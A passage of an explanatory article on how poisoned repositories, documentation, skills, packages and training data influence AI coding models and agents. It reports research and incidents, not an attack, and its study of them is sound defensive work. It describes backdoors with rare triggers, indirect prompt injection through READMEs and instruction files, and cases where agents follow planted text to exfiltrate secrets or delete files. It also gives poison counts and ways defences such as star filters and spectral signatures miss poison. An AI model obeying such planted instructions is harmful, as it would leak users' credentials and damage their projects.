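# Poisoned code repositories and documentation: how they influence AI coding models and the people who use them

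## How repositories and documentation reach AI coding tools

AI coding tools write, complete, explain or change software using a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the fragment likely to come next. These models learn from material that other people have published, including source code, manuals, forum answers and the change histories of software projects. The tools also read more of this material while they work. Poisoning means deliberately altering something that a model learns from or reads in order to change the model's behaviour. It often affects downstream users, who rely on software or model output influenced by a source they never chose or inspected.

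The harm a poisoned source can do depends partly on the tool. A coding model returns text, and a programmer decides whether to keep it. A coding agent is a coding model that can also read files, run commands and change a project by itself, so a harmful line of code may run before anyone looks at it.

### Who can change public code

Most public code is stored in repositories. The glossary of GitHub, the largest site that hosts them, compares a repository to a project folder that contains all the project's files, including documentation, and each file's earlier versions. A recorded change is called a commit, and the person who manages the project is called its maintainer.

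On a public repository, anyone can open an issue, which is a note reporting a fault or requesting a feature. A stranger who wants to change the files makes a personal copy (a fork), edits it, and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the original. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes a model for open-source projects in which the stranger needs no permission to edit the fork, but the project's collaborators accept or reject the proposal. A project requires an approving review before any merge only if an administrator turns that rule on. Anyone with an account can therefore publish text in their own repository, but changing the files in someone else's requires a maintainer's consent or the stolen login of a person with write access.

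A package is reusable code that developers install from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The packages a program needs to run are called its dependencies. npm describes its registry as a public database that both hobbyists and companies contribute to. New contributors start by signing up for an account, and no human reviewer approves a package before it appears.

### One request and seven ways in

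Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding agent to "add card payments to my app". Outside material can get into the answer in several ways, the earliest of which happened years before the request.

A model's developer begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, on text and code gathered mostly from the public web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists technical documentation, source code and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dates the company's crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026), for a coding model, lists public GitHub repositories, pull requests, commit histories and community question-and-answer sites. European law requires developers to publish such summaries, but they seldom let an outsider check whether a particular repository was included.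 AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by an Irish research group that found 80 summaries, reports vague and incomplete information. Open datasets are easier to inspect. One of them, The Stack v2, holds about 900 billion tokens (word fragments), according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). They come mainly from the Software Heritage archive of public code, with pull requests, issues and notebooks added.

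Automatic filters do most of the checking at this scale. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA built the data for midtraining, a stage that many developers now place after pretraining. NVIDIA collected 12.1 million merged pull requests from repositories with at least ten stars, along with descriptions, linked issues and review discussions where available. The filters checked licences, redacted secrets and removed low-quality patches. When a pull request answered an issue, a language model judged whether the two matched. *Seed-Coder* (2025) was stricter, taking its 74 million commits from repositories with at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. These rules mostly measure popularity and tidiness. Stars are bookmarks that any user can add, and attackers have bought or faked them to make malicious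 repositories look popular.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset to adapt it to a task. The developer picks the examples, so outsiders have less opportunity to influence the data, but public code is still one of the sources. Microsoft used other models to generate questions and answers about repositories and files. It also used prompts from people who use GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, and had not opted out, after removing the records of tool use.

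When the shop owner's request arrives, the agent may look up the payment service's current manual, because such services change their interfaces often. Fetching documents during use and adding them to the text the model works from is called retrieval. Context7 is a popular retrieval service that supplies library documentation to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library on Context7 and attach "custom rules" for AI assistants, which the service passed on exactly as submitted. The security firm Noma Labs disclosed the flaw on 18 February 2026, and the operator released a fix five days later. There is no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

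The agent also opens the shop's own repository. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. The agent joins its developer's standing instructions, any skills or rules the user has set up, and the request into one text. It sends this text to the model, carries out the action the model returns, adds what it found to the text, and calls the model again. The README, the source files and the tests can therefore all end up in the same text as the request. If the shop's app started as a copy of a stranger's template, the stranger wrote much of what the agent now reads.

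An instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, is written solely for coding agents and tells them how to work on a project: which commands install it, which tests to run and what style to follow. According to the AGENTS.md website, more than 60,000 open-source projects use the format, and agents automatically read the copy nearest to the file they are editing and will try to run the test commands it lists. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) lists Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's coding agent among the tools that adopted it. A skill is similar but portable, a shareable folder of instructions and sometimes scripts that shows an agent how to do a task. The shop owner might have installed one for "secure checkout pages" weeks earlier and forgotten it.

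Last, the agent installs a payment package. Once the agent has chosen a malicious package, the package doesn't have to mislead the model, because its code runs with the permissions of whoever installed it. npm deliberately makes packages hard to withdraw, and it never lets a published version change. Authors may remove a new package within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Otherwise, authors can mark it as deprecated, which leaves it available with a warning. The registry's staff can also act on reports of abuse.

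| Entry point | Who can write to it | Who reviews it | How long a change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining data | Anyone whose code or web page a collector picks up | Mostly automatic filters | As long as the model stays in use | Find the material, remove it and train again |
| Fine-tuning data | The developer and its suppliers; indirectly, authors of public code they draw on | The developer | As long as the model stays in use | Drop the examples and repeat the fine-tuning |
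| Retrieved documentation | The library's maintainers; on open platforms, anyone who registers a library | The platform, if it checks | Until someone corrects the page and stored copies expire | Correct or withdraw the page |
| The repository's own files | Collaborators; strangers through a pull request | Maintainers | Until a later commit removes it; old copies keep it | Revert the change and update every copy |
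| Instruction files | The same people | Maintainers | The same, and agents load the file unasked | Revert the change and update every copy |
| Skills | The skill's author | The user who installs it, sometimes a registry | Until the user deletes or replaces the folder | Delete the skill |
| Packages | Anyone, under a new name; maintainers, under an existing one | Maintainers; the registry, largely after publication | Installed copies stay until users replace them | Remove or deprecate the version; users install a clean one |

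### Absorbed in training, or read during use

A harmless invention shows the difference between the table's first two rows and the rest. A prankster publishes a few hundred small programs. They are ordinary, except that any program dealing with penguins prints its messages in green. A model later learns from them. Asked for a program that lists the parrots in a zoo, it writes normal code; asked for one that lists the penguins, it writes code that prints in green. The green text is a backdoor, which is behaviour learned from poisoned training data that appears only when a certain pattern is present. The mention of penguins is the trigger, the pattern in the input that sets the backdoor off. Somebody who tested the model on parrots, owls and finches would find nothing wrong with it. (A few hundred is a realistic number: Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant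 Number of Poison Samples*, put the requirement as low as 250 documents.)

The prankster could get the same green text without any training by adding an instruction to one project's README for agents to print penguin messages in green. This leaves no backdoor because the model has not changed. Once a maintainer deletes the instruction, the next agent to read the file writes normal code.

Deleting a program does not change a model that has already learned from it. Microsoft states that its coding model does not keep learning from new data in production, so a correction has to wait for a later version. Even then, the new version may learn from a copy of the deleted program. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the EngGPT2 model learned partly from a code collection whose maintainers had processed removal requests only up to 9 February 2023. A file whose author requested its removal that March would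 still be in the collection.

A training set can also keep an old version of a file and drop the repaired one. Datasets increasingly include every version of every file in a repository, and dataset builders have tools that group the near-copies and keep one from each group. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used tool of this kind over the histories of 306 randomly chosen public repositories and a smaller set of mature ones. It kept the current version of only 40 to 52 per cent of files, but simply sorting the versions newest first raised this to 94 per cent. Chopra studied ordinary edits, not poison, but without this sorting a future training set may likewise keep a bad line that a maintainer has already removed.

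Repairing the finished model is harder. Researchers have tried "unlearning", adjusting a model so that particular training data no longer influences it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites earlier work in which leading methods failed to remove poisoning. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining from scratch also fails if some of the poison remains undiscovered in the data. Their method starts with only part of the poison identified and reduces the model's accuracy less than its predecessor, so partial repair may be possible.

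Material that an agent reads during use can influence it only while something still serves that material, but the effects can last longer. Code the agent has already written stays in the app, and an attacker keeps any password already stolen. Copies of the material can also survive. An old npm support post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, reported several thousand private mirrors of the registry, each of which received a new public package within two or three seconds. The same material can also reach models through training, since a README that misleads agents this month may be in next year's training data. Reverting the change does not prevent this where datasets include whole repository histories, because the poisoned version remains in the history.

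### Why planted text can act as a command

In some older systems, data could act as commands. Telephone networks once carried their control tones on the same line as voices, so a caller with the right whistle could operate the exchange. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a redesign stopped this by sending control signals over a separate channel. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with queries that fix in advance which part is the command and which is a value.

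Language models have no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that a model receives one stretch of text and predicts what should follow it. That text includes the developer's rules, the user's request and any page fetched from the web, and nothing in the mechanism marks one part as an order and another as information. Developers can label the parts and train a model to give some of them more weight, but these measures only reduce the risk without fully separating instructions from information. David C doubts that anyone will ever solve the problem completely, and advises designers to limit what a misled system can do.

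Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. In David C's example, a job applicant with no direct access to the screening system hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it.

Coding makes the problem worse because legitimate documentation is full of commands. A payment manual, for example, includes steps for installing software, running commands and pasting a key into a certain file. An agent that followed a rule like "never obey text found in documents" would be useless for the job, so agents have to tell proper setup steps from improper ones by their content. Under the AGENTS.md specification, a user's explicit request overrides the file, which settles conflicts between the two but doesn't help when a planted step contradicts nothing the user asked for.

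### What an attacker may want

One aim of poisoning is to make a model suggest insecure code. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes how to do this to the tools of its day, which completed a programmer's half-written line. The attacker picks a "bait", such as an outdated encryption setting, and a trigger, such as any line where a programmer has to choose a setting. The trigger has to be something victims already write, since the attacker does not control what they type. The attacker then publishes files in which the bait follows the trigger, and needs only for those files to end up in the training data. One of the paper's baits, an encryption mode called ECB, encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so patterns in the data remain visible. It looks plausible, and the shop's app might use it to protect card details. The paper also describes a targeted version,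 in which the model offers the bait only inside one victim's project.

Another aim is to make the tool recommend or install a malicious dependency, a package that the attacker controls. A third is to steal credentials, the passwords and access keys stored on a developer's machine. A fourth is sabotage, such as deleting files or planting faults. Noma Labs combined theft and sabotage in its demonstration against Context7, where the planted rules instructed an assistant to send out files containing secrets and then delete local files as a "cleanup".

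These aims require different kinds of access. Attackers can introduce bad code and bad package names through training data. They need an account, material that passes the filters, and patience, and there is no guarantee that any given model will be trained on the material. Theft and deletion require something to run on the victim's machine, so a more direct route is a file that an agent reads or a package that it installs. For a repository that people already trust, Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker gets a pull request merged or takes over a contributor's account. To publish a new package or post on an open documentation platform, an attacker may only need to register.

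A plausible mechanism does not prove that poisoning works or that it spreads, and the two questions need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can work out how many people one altered source could reach by reasoning about its copies and users. Experiments on training data can show how little poisoned data is needed to plant a backdoor in a model and whether the backdoor survives later training, while experiments with documents and repositories show how often an agent carries out a planted instruction. Both kinds of experiment usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the poisoned material produced the harmful result. Researchers can also test whether models already in public use recommend harmful links or packages that do not exist. Surveys of published documentation and skill registries can show how much dangerous material is already in circulation,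 and incident reports can show whether real attackers have used it and whom they hurt. The important measures of a defence are how far it lowers the success rate and how much useful work it blocks.

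## Why one poisoned source can affect many users

An attacker who alters one source can affect many people in two ways. First, many tools may read the same poisoned source, such as the manual page of a popular library. Second, affected projects may republish the poisoned content, and new projects then pick it up from copies that the attacker never touched.

Neither pattern requires AI, since programmers were copying flawed code from shared sources long before coding models could do it for them. Dark Reading's *Researchers Highlight How Poisoned LLMs Can Suggest Vulnerable Code* mentions a study of 2,560 C++ snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 69 of which contained vulnerabilities. Vulnerable code from those 69 had ended up in more than 2,800 public projects, about 40 per snippet, presumably by accident.

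### Broadcast and chain spread

For broadcast, the expected harm is a simple product:

people affected = readers × chance that a reader's tool fetches the material × chance that the tool acts on it

"Readers" means everyone whose tools could reach the source, whether or not they do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 developers use coding tools with a payment library whose manual has a poisoned page. If 2 per cent of their tools fetch the page while it is up, and 10 per cent of those act on the planted text, the page affects 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 200 people.

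The same formula applies to poison in a model's training data, but the readers are now all the users of every model trained on that data. "Fetching" now means that the poison passed the developer's filters and the user's request contains the trigger.

Chain spread depends on R, the average number of new projects that each affected project infects. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. It has three parts:

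R = projects that copy from an affected project each month × months until someone removes the poison × chance that a copy takes hold and passes the poison on

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four projects a month copy from an infected one, the poison stays in place for two months, and a quarter of the copies infect the project that made them. Then R = 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2. The original project infects two others, those two infect four, and after ten rounds the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 infected projects. If R is below one, each round is smaller than the last on average, and the expected total never exceeds 1 / (1 − R).

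The table applies the same three improvements to both examples.

| What changes (all numbers invented) | People affected by broadcast | R | Projects affected by chain spread after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 2 | 2,047 |
| Review stops half of the attempts | 100 | 1 | 11 |
| Removal comes four times sooner | 50 | 0.5 | about 2 |
| Models act on planted text 60 per cent less often | 80 | 0.8 | about 5 |
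| All three | 10 | 0.1 | about 1 |

Halving the number of attempts that succeed halves the number of people a broadcast affects, but it nearly eliminates the chain, because a chain stops growing once R falls to one. A broadcast has no such threshold, so if the manual page had 100 million readers instead of 100,000, it would still affect 10,000 people with all three improvements in place. Mediocre defences can therefore be enough against a chain, but a very popular source remains dangerous even with fairly good defences.

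Both formulas give averages, which can hide large differences between cases. Suppose one project in 500 infects 1,000 others and the rest infect none. R is still 2, but 499 out of 500 chains end at the first project, while the other infects 1,000 more in its first step. Similarly, the 200 victims of the manual page could be spread across every coding tool or could all use a single vulnerable one. A real chain also slows down as it runs out of uninfected projects, which isn't included in the formula for chains.

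A poisoned dependency mostly spreads by broadcast, from one source to many users. If a shop's app needs package A, and A needs package B, installing the app also fetches B, so an attacker who poisons B does not have to change A or the app. The poison spreads in a chain only if it alters A or another project and people then get it from that project.

Measuring each of these factors could show that the argument is wrong. Broadcast would matter little if tools rarely fetched altered material or almost never acted on it, and so would chain spread if each affected project infected fewer than one other on average.

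### Where reach is concentrated

Some sources are used far more widely than others. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the dependencies among the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. The five most depended-on packages each had between 134,774 and 166,086 other packages relying on them, directly or through intermediate packages, which is about a fifth to a quarter of the registry.

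Somebody who installed an average package was implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Few developers could have named them. The average package listed only 2.8 direct dependencies in 2018, up from 1.3 in 2011, but each of those brought its own dependencies, and the number of indirect dependencies grew much faster.

Control was even more concentrated among maintainer accounts. Zimmermann and colleagues repeatedly picked the maintainer who would add the most new packages to the combined reach, and found that 20 accounts were enough to reach more than half of npm. They also examined event-stream, a package that an attacker took over in 2018 by persuading its maintainer to hand over publishing rights. It had a reach of 5,466 packages, and 1,165 other packages had at least as much reach, so it was not an especially influential target.

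These figures measure exposure, and actual harm would be smaller. A project can use a lock file, which holds every dependency at an exact version until someone regenerates the file. This keeps out a newly poisoned release, but it also keeps out the fix if the project has already locked in a bad version. A package that depends on a poisoned one may also have no users.

Concentration also helps defenders. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that properly vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the average number of unvetted maintainers behind an installation. Checking code would take more work, because reviewing one new release of each of the 400 most popular packages would mean reading over 100,000 changed lines. These measures were only proposals. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) reports that developers still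 worry about widely used packages that nobody maintains, and about security tools that raise so many alerts that real threats are hard to pick out.

One poisoned source can also reach many users through shared training data. Collecting and cleaning code at scale is expensive, so developers reuse a handful of public collections, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls the "bedrock" of open-source code models. The newest large one is The Stack v3, released in 2026 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, its training version holds code from 173 million repositories, roughly 4.9 trillion tokens. A poisoned file in it could reach every model trained on the collection. How far this applies to the leading commercial models is less clear, because their developers disclose much less about their data.

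Documentation services are a third bottleneck. Context7, which used to pass on submitted "custom rules" unchanged, supplies documentation to several competing coding tools. An attacker who registered a library there could have reached users of all these tools without having to learn how each one worked.

### Getting poison into a shared dataset

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money could do this in practice. They studied image collections and Wikipedia, but the weaknesses they found came from how people assemble datasets.

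The image collections were lists of web addresses with captions. Each user of the data downloaded the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list came out. By then some of the domains had expired, and whoever bought one could serve any picture from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. They bought a few domains to count visitors and identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but they served no images.

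They then simulated the attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the collection, made the resulting model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials.

Wikipedia was instead vulnerable because it publishes copies of its articles on a schedule, and developers train on those copies. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the copying process would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an attacker could make a bad edit just before the article was copied, and the copy would keep it. Without making any test edits, the researchers estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles, though they acknowledged that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below that.

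The maintainers of six image collections have since published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let users check whether a file has changed. Three collections that appeared after the first version of the paper still lacked them. Hash checks can also reject harmless images. In one collection of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, though most had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

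Expired domains are not a problem for The Stack v3, because it includes the files themselves, but the timing problem partly remains. Hugging Face downloaded the current state of each repository's main branch, without its history, and finished on 7 August 2025. A maintainer could therefore keep poison out only by removing it before the crawler arrived. But an attacker would have had to guess when the crawler was coming, unless someone had announced a timetable, as Wikipedia does.

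### Buying popularity, and the 600-star claim

People often judge a repository by its stars, and some AI developers use stars to filter their training sets. For *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else, and groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same repositories within the same short periods. In the paper's updated version, they count 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had probably run campaigns to obtain them. Sellers charged between $0.10 and $2.00 a star.

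The practice surged in 2024. In July, suspected campaigns were behind about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars. Most of the repositories with suspected campaigns seem to have been traps for people looking for pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

Yet the fake stars gave the repositories little reach. He and colleagues found only 78 of the 18,617 repositories on GitHub's Trending page, though they had records for only five programming languages. Only 229 had packages in a public registry, and about 70 per cent of those packages had no other package depending on them. Fake stars were associated with a small rise in genuine ones over the next two months, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, but the association then turned negative.

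However, an attacker who wants to influence a model may not need to win over human users. Shenao Yan, who co-wrote a paper on poisoning code-completion models, told Dark Reading that developers typically choose repositories for fine-tuning by their stars, and that 600 stars are enough to put a repository in the top 5,000 for Python. At the prices above, 600 stars would cost between $60 and $1,200.

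Yan's figure shows where a repository ranks, but not how often developers choose training data from the top of that ranking. Published selection rules vary widely. 600 stars would have far exceeded the ten that NVIDIA required for pull requests, but Seed-Coder's rules for commits also required things that buying stars does not provide, such as months of maintenance. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face required at least five stars for forks and set no minimum for other repositories, and several of the displayed entries have no stars.

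Stars do matter when several repositories contain nearly identical files, because Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars. An attacker could in principle buy stars to get a poisoned copy kept, but the rule normally keeps the original of a well-known file.

Some developers have reason to ignore stars. *OpenCoder* (2024) reports that a model trained only on repositories with at least five stars did worse than one trained on a broader selection. The 600-star claim is therefore plausible for a fine-tuning set chosen by popularity alone, but it doesn't apply to training data in general. Many repositories with no stars get into pretraining data, and others would be excluded by a different filter however many stars they had.

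### What agents add

Planted text in a manual once worked only if a person read the page, decided the step made sense and typed the command. An agent can do all of this itself, often without anyone else opening the page. This raises both chances in the broadcast formula, because an agent may look up documentation for a task that an experienced programmer would do from memory, and there may be no human reader to notice something odd.

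The agent also acts with its user's permissions, as installed packages do. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a package can normally read files and use the network. A sentence in a README can have similar effects if an agent follows it. Many agents ask for approval before they run a command, but this protects people only while they pay attention. Neal Swaelens of the security company Protect AI told Dark Reading that developers may check carefully at first and later approve everything "without a second thought".

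How often an agent acts on poisoned content depends heavily on what its user has asked for. Zhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.4 model 1,920 times in poisoned repositories and recorded whether it sent a planted secret to a mock server. It did so in 45.5 per cent of runs when asked to run the project's tests, and in 8.6 per cent when asked to fix a bug. Running the tests executes the poisoned file directly, whereas a bug fix may never touch it. The invented 10 per cent in the worked example falls between these two rates.

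Agents could also help poisoned text spread from one project to another. If an agent copies planted text into its own project's instruction file, the next agent to work there will read it, and so will agents in any project that starts as a copy of that one. Worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves, can spread without an agent's help.

### Why the harm may be smaller

The oldest objection to worries about poisoned training data is that the poison would be too diluted to matter. The Stack v3 has 4.9 trillion tokens. If an attacker got 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each into it, those documents would make up about one twenty-millionth of the total. Public code is already full of mistakes, and models trained on it still write mostly working programs. Heavy filtering shrinks the attacker's share of the crawl further. *Seed-Coder* removed about 98 per cent of its raw GitHub data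 in preprocessing, before a separate model scored the remaining files for quality.

The problem with this objection is that an attacker's examples all teach the same thing, while ordinary mistakes vary so much that no particular one dominates. A model also predicts the next fragment from the text before it, so examples compete mainly with others that have a similar context. An attacker who wants to change how a model sorts a list in Python has to compete with a vast number of correct examples, but one who picks a rare trigger may face almost none. The experiment with 1,000 images showed that a tiny share of poisoned examples can be enough, and Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changes as the training set grows. Dilution probably protects common programming tasks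 much better than obscure ones.

An attacker can't easily get around dilution by copying a poisoned file many times, either. *The Stack* (2022) notes that people routinely clone and reuse each other's repositories, which fills public code with near-duplicates. Builders of training sets remove most of these to improve quality, and this also removes repeated copies of poisoned files. Deduplication therefore weakens chain spread as a route into training, but it doesn't protect people who use the copied projects.

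The objection that poisoned material is taken down quickly is stronger for material that tools read during use. When He and colleagues checked the repositories in the fake-star campaigns they studied, about 90 per cent were no longer on GitHub, and 84 per cent had shown less than ten days of activity. If a dataset builder crawled GitHub once a year, a repository that stayed up for ten days would have less than a 3 per cent chance of being online during the crawl. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding a Wikipedia snapshot for a day would let editors undo 90 per cent of the bad edits they eventually revert, compared with 50 per cent if it were held for five minutes.

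But taking down repositories works best against attackers who are easy to notice. He et al. describe one repository that looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. A year later, 175 of its 197 suspected fake stars were still there. When poisoned content has been copied from one source to another, deleting the original also leaves every copy in place.

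Differences between models also limit how many users one poisoned source can affect. Developers use different data, filters and safety training, so an attack that works on one tool may fail on another. Zhu and colleagues got markedly different attack success rates when they tried other agents and models on the same kind of poisoned repository. This variation protects users as a group more than it protects any individual, and it protects them less where many tools share a model, a training dataset or a documentation service.

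A poisoned source usually competes with correct ones. An agent that reads a planted page about a famous library may also have learned from thousands of good examples, or may fetch the official manual. For training data, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only if it appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. This rule would be hard to apply to a library released last month, which may have only one page about it.

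## Experiments that poison training data

Researchers usually test poisoning by training a model themselves. They add a known number of poisoned examples to ordinary code or text, train on the mixture, and compare the result with a model trained only on clean data. This shows whether poison works once it is in a training set, but not whether an attacker could get it into somebody else's. Most experimenters can also only afford to train models far smaller than the ones programmers now use.

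### Insecure suggestions from added files

Schuster and colleagues ran an early data-poisoning experiment in 2020. They took 3,600 of the most-starred repositories on GitHub, trained two code-completion tools on 2,800 of them, and kept the rest for testing. One used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the other used Pythia, a smaller design that had already shipped in an extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio editor.

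The researchers tried three baits. The first was ECB, an encryption mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. The second was SSLv3, an outdated version of the protocol that protects web connections. Its name looks very much like that of a safe option. The third was a low iteration count for turning a password into an encryption key, which lets an attacker test password guesses quickly.

To make the poisoned files, the researchers searched public code for lines where a programmer had to make one of these choices. They inserted such lines into ordinary files and replaced the programmer's choice with the bait. For each attack, they added at least 800 of these files to the training data and then trained the tool from scratch.

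To aim the attack at one project, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to find features that appear in most of the project's files and almost nowhere else, such as a header comment or a line that loads the project's main module. They copied these features into the files with the bait, then added other files that lacked the features and had the secure answer on the same line. A model trained on both sets could learn to make the insecure choice only in that project.

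To test the tools, Schuster and colleagues took real files the tools had never seen, inserted a line that required a choice, and recorded how often the bait was the top suggestion.

| Tool and bait | Untargeted attack: all projects | Targeted attack: the chosen projects | Targeted attack: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 0.4 → 75.7 | 0.3 → 49.3 | 0.8 → 41.1 |
| GPT-2, ECB | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 23.1 |
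| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 2.8 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 12.1 | 2.8 → 1.1 |
| Pythia, ECB | 0.0 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 0.0 → 59.5 | 0.0 → 47.2 | 0.0 → 1.1 |

*Percentage of cases in which the bait was the top suggestion, before and after poisoning.*

The results varied widely. The low iteration count became GPT-2's usual suggestion, but the untargeted SSLv3 attack on the same model made the bait slightly less common as the top suggestion. Targeting worked well for the SSLv3 attack on Pythia. With GPT-2, much of the effect spread to projects the attacker was not targeting, which would give more people a chance to notice it. Measuring general accuracy would not have revealed the poisoning of GPT-2, because the right completion was among the tool's top five suggestions 92.7 per cent of the time both before and after the attack.

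In a stronger result from the same paper, a poisoned tool recommended ECB with 100 per cent confidence inside the victim's project. To get this result, the researchers fine-tuned a finished model directly on the poisoned files, which an attacker could do only with control of the model. An attacker who can only publish code should expect the figures in the table.

This attack also needed a lot of poison, an average of 350,000 lines. The average repository in the collection had 89 code files and about 17,000 lines. An attacker could spread the poison over several repositories, but could hardly hide it in a pull request. TrojanPuzzle (2023) and CodeBreaker (2024) showed that scanning files for visibly insecure code misses some poison.

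### Twenty examples among hundreds of thousands

Later researchers tested how little poisoned data an attack needs. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied one training condition at a time, using code summarisation, in which a model writes a short description of a function. Reviewers use such summaries to judge proposed changes, so a false one could help harmful code pass review. But the poisoned model only had to produce a fixed sentence, which is much simpler than writing a program with a hidden flaw, so the counts below may not apply to attacks on code generation.

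Each poisoned example was a Java function with one planted line that did nothing, paired with a misleading sentence in place of its real description. The researchers fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, and counted an attack as successful only when the model produced exactly the misleading sentence.

In a training set of 10,000 examples, a single poisoned example had no effect. As the number of poisoned examples increased from three to nine, the attack's success rate rose from zero to more than 80 per cent for all but one combination of model and trigger.

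For larger training sets, the researchers used 20 poisoned examples. Half of the repositories in their Java collection contribute at least 20 functions, so one poisoned repository could plausibly supply them all. With 20 poisoned examples among 300,000, CodeT5 produced the planted sentence in 82.9 per cent of tests when the planted line was always the same.

The paper's best-known claim is that 20 poisoned examples in the full training set of 454,451 were enough to implant a backdoor. The planted sentence did sometimes appear, but success rates ranged from zero to 14.1 per cent. The trigger that had done so well on CodeT5 with a training set of 300,000 worked only 2.2 per cent of the time with the full set. In PLBART, 20 examples failed to implant the backdoor in any training set of 100,000 or more.

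The proportion of poisoned examples can't by itself explain these results. One poisoned example in 10,000 did nothing, but 20 in 200,000, the same proportion, worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+ with every type of trigger. More clean data can still overwhelm an attack that has barely enough poison. Increasing the number of examples from 300,000 to 454,451 nearly eliminated the effect of a previously successful attack.

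Batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update in training, also had a large effect. With one training example in a thousand poisoned, the attack's average success rate fell from over 80 per cent at a batch size of one to under 5 per cent at 32. A poisoned example processed alone determines the whole update, but in a batch of 32 it is combined with 31 others that mostly push the model towards normal behaviour.

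Wang and colleagues used a batch size of one in most of their experiments, so their main results come from the setting that most favours the attacker. They argue that developers whose hardware has little memory often use small batches, which is true of hobbyists and small teams but not of the companies that train the leading models. Large batches also made the three models worse at summarising, and PLBART became nearly useless, so part of the drop in the attack's success may reflect poor learning.

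Longer training could weaken the attack. With five poisoned examples among 10,000, the attack on CodeT5+ succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after four passes through the data, but only about 25 per cent of the time after ten. The researchers suspect that the model had memorised the five functions and no longer recognised the planted line anywhere else.

The researchers also tried spectral signatures, a common defence that flags training examples whose internal representations in the model stand out. Earlier studies had reported over 90 per cent precision when one example in a hundred was poisoned. Here it found none of the 8 poisoned examples among 10,000, and none of the 20 among 300,000. The researchers let it flag one and a half times as many examples as they had poisoned, or 12 and 30. A looser setting might have caught a few, but it would also have discarded more good data.

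### Coding style as a trigger

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used the layout of the victim's code as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a tool that automatically adjusts spacing and line breaks without changing what the program does, and 68 per cent of the leading Python projects the researchers checked enforce a particular style on contributions. If a model wrote vulnerable code only for users of one formatter, the requests that triggered it would look normal.

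The attacker in this experiment downloads an open model, fine-tunes it, and publishes the result as an improved version, rather than posting code and waiting for a crawler to collect it. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The method also worked on models with 7, 14 and 70 billion parameters.

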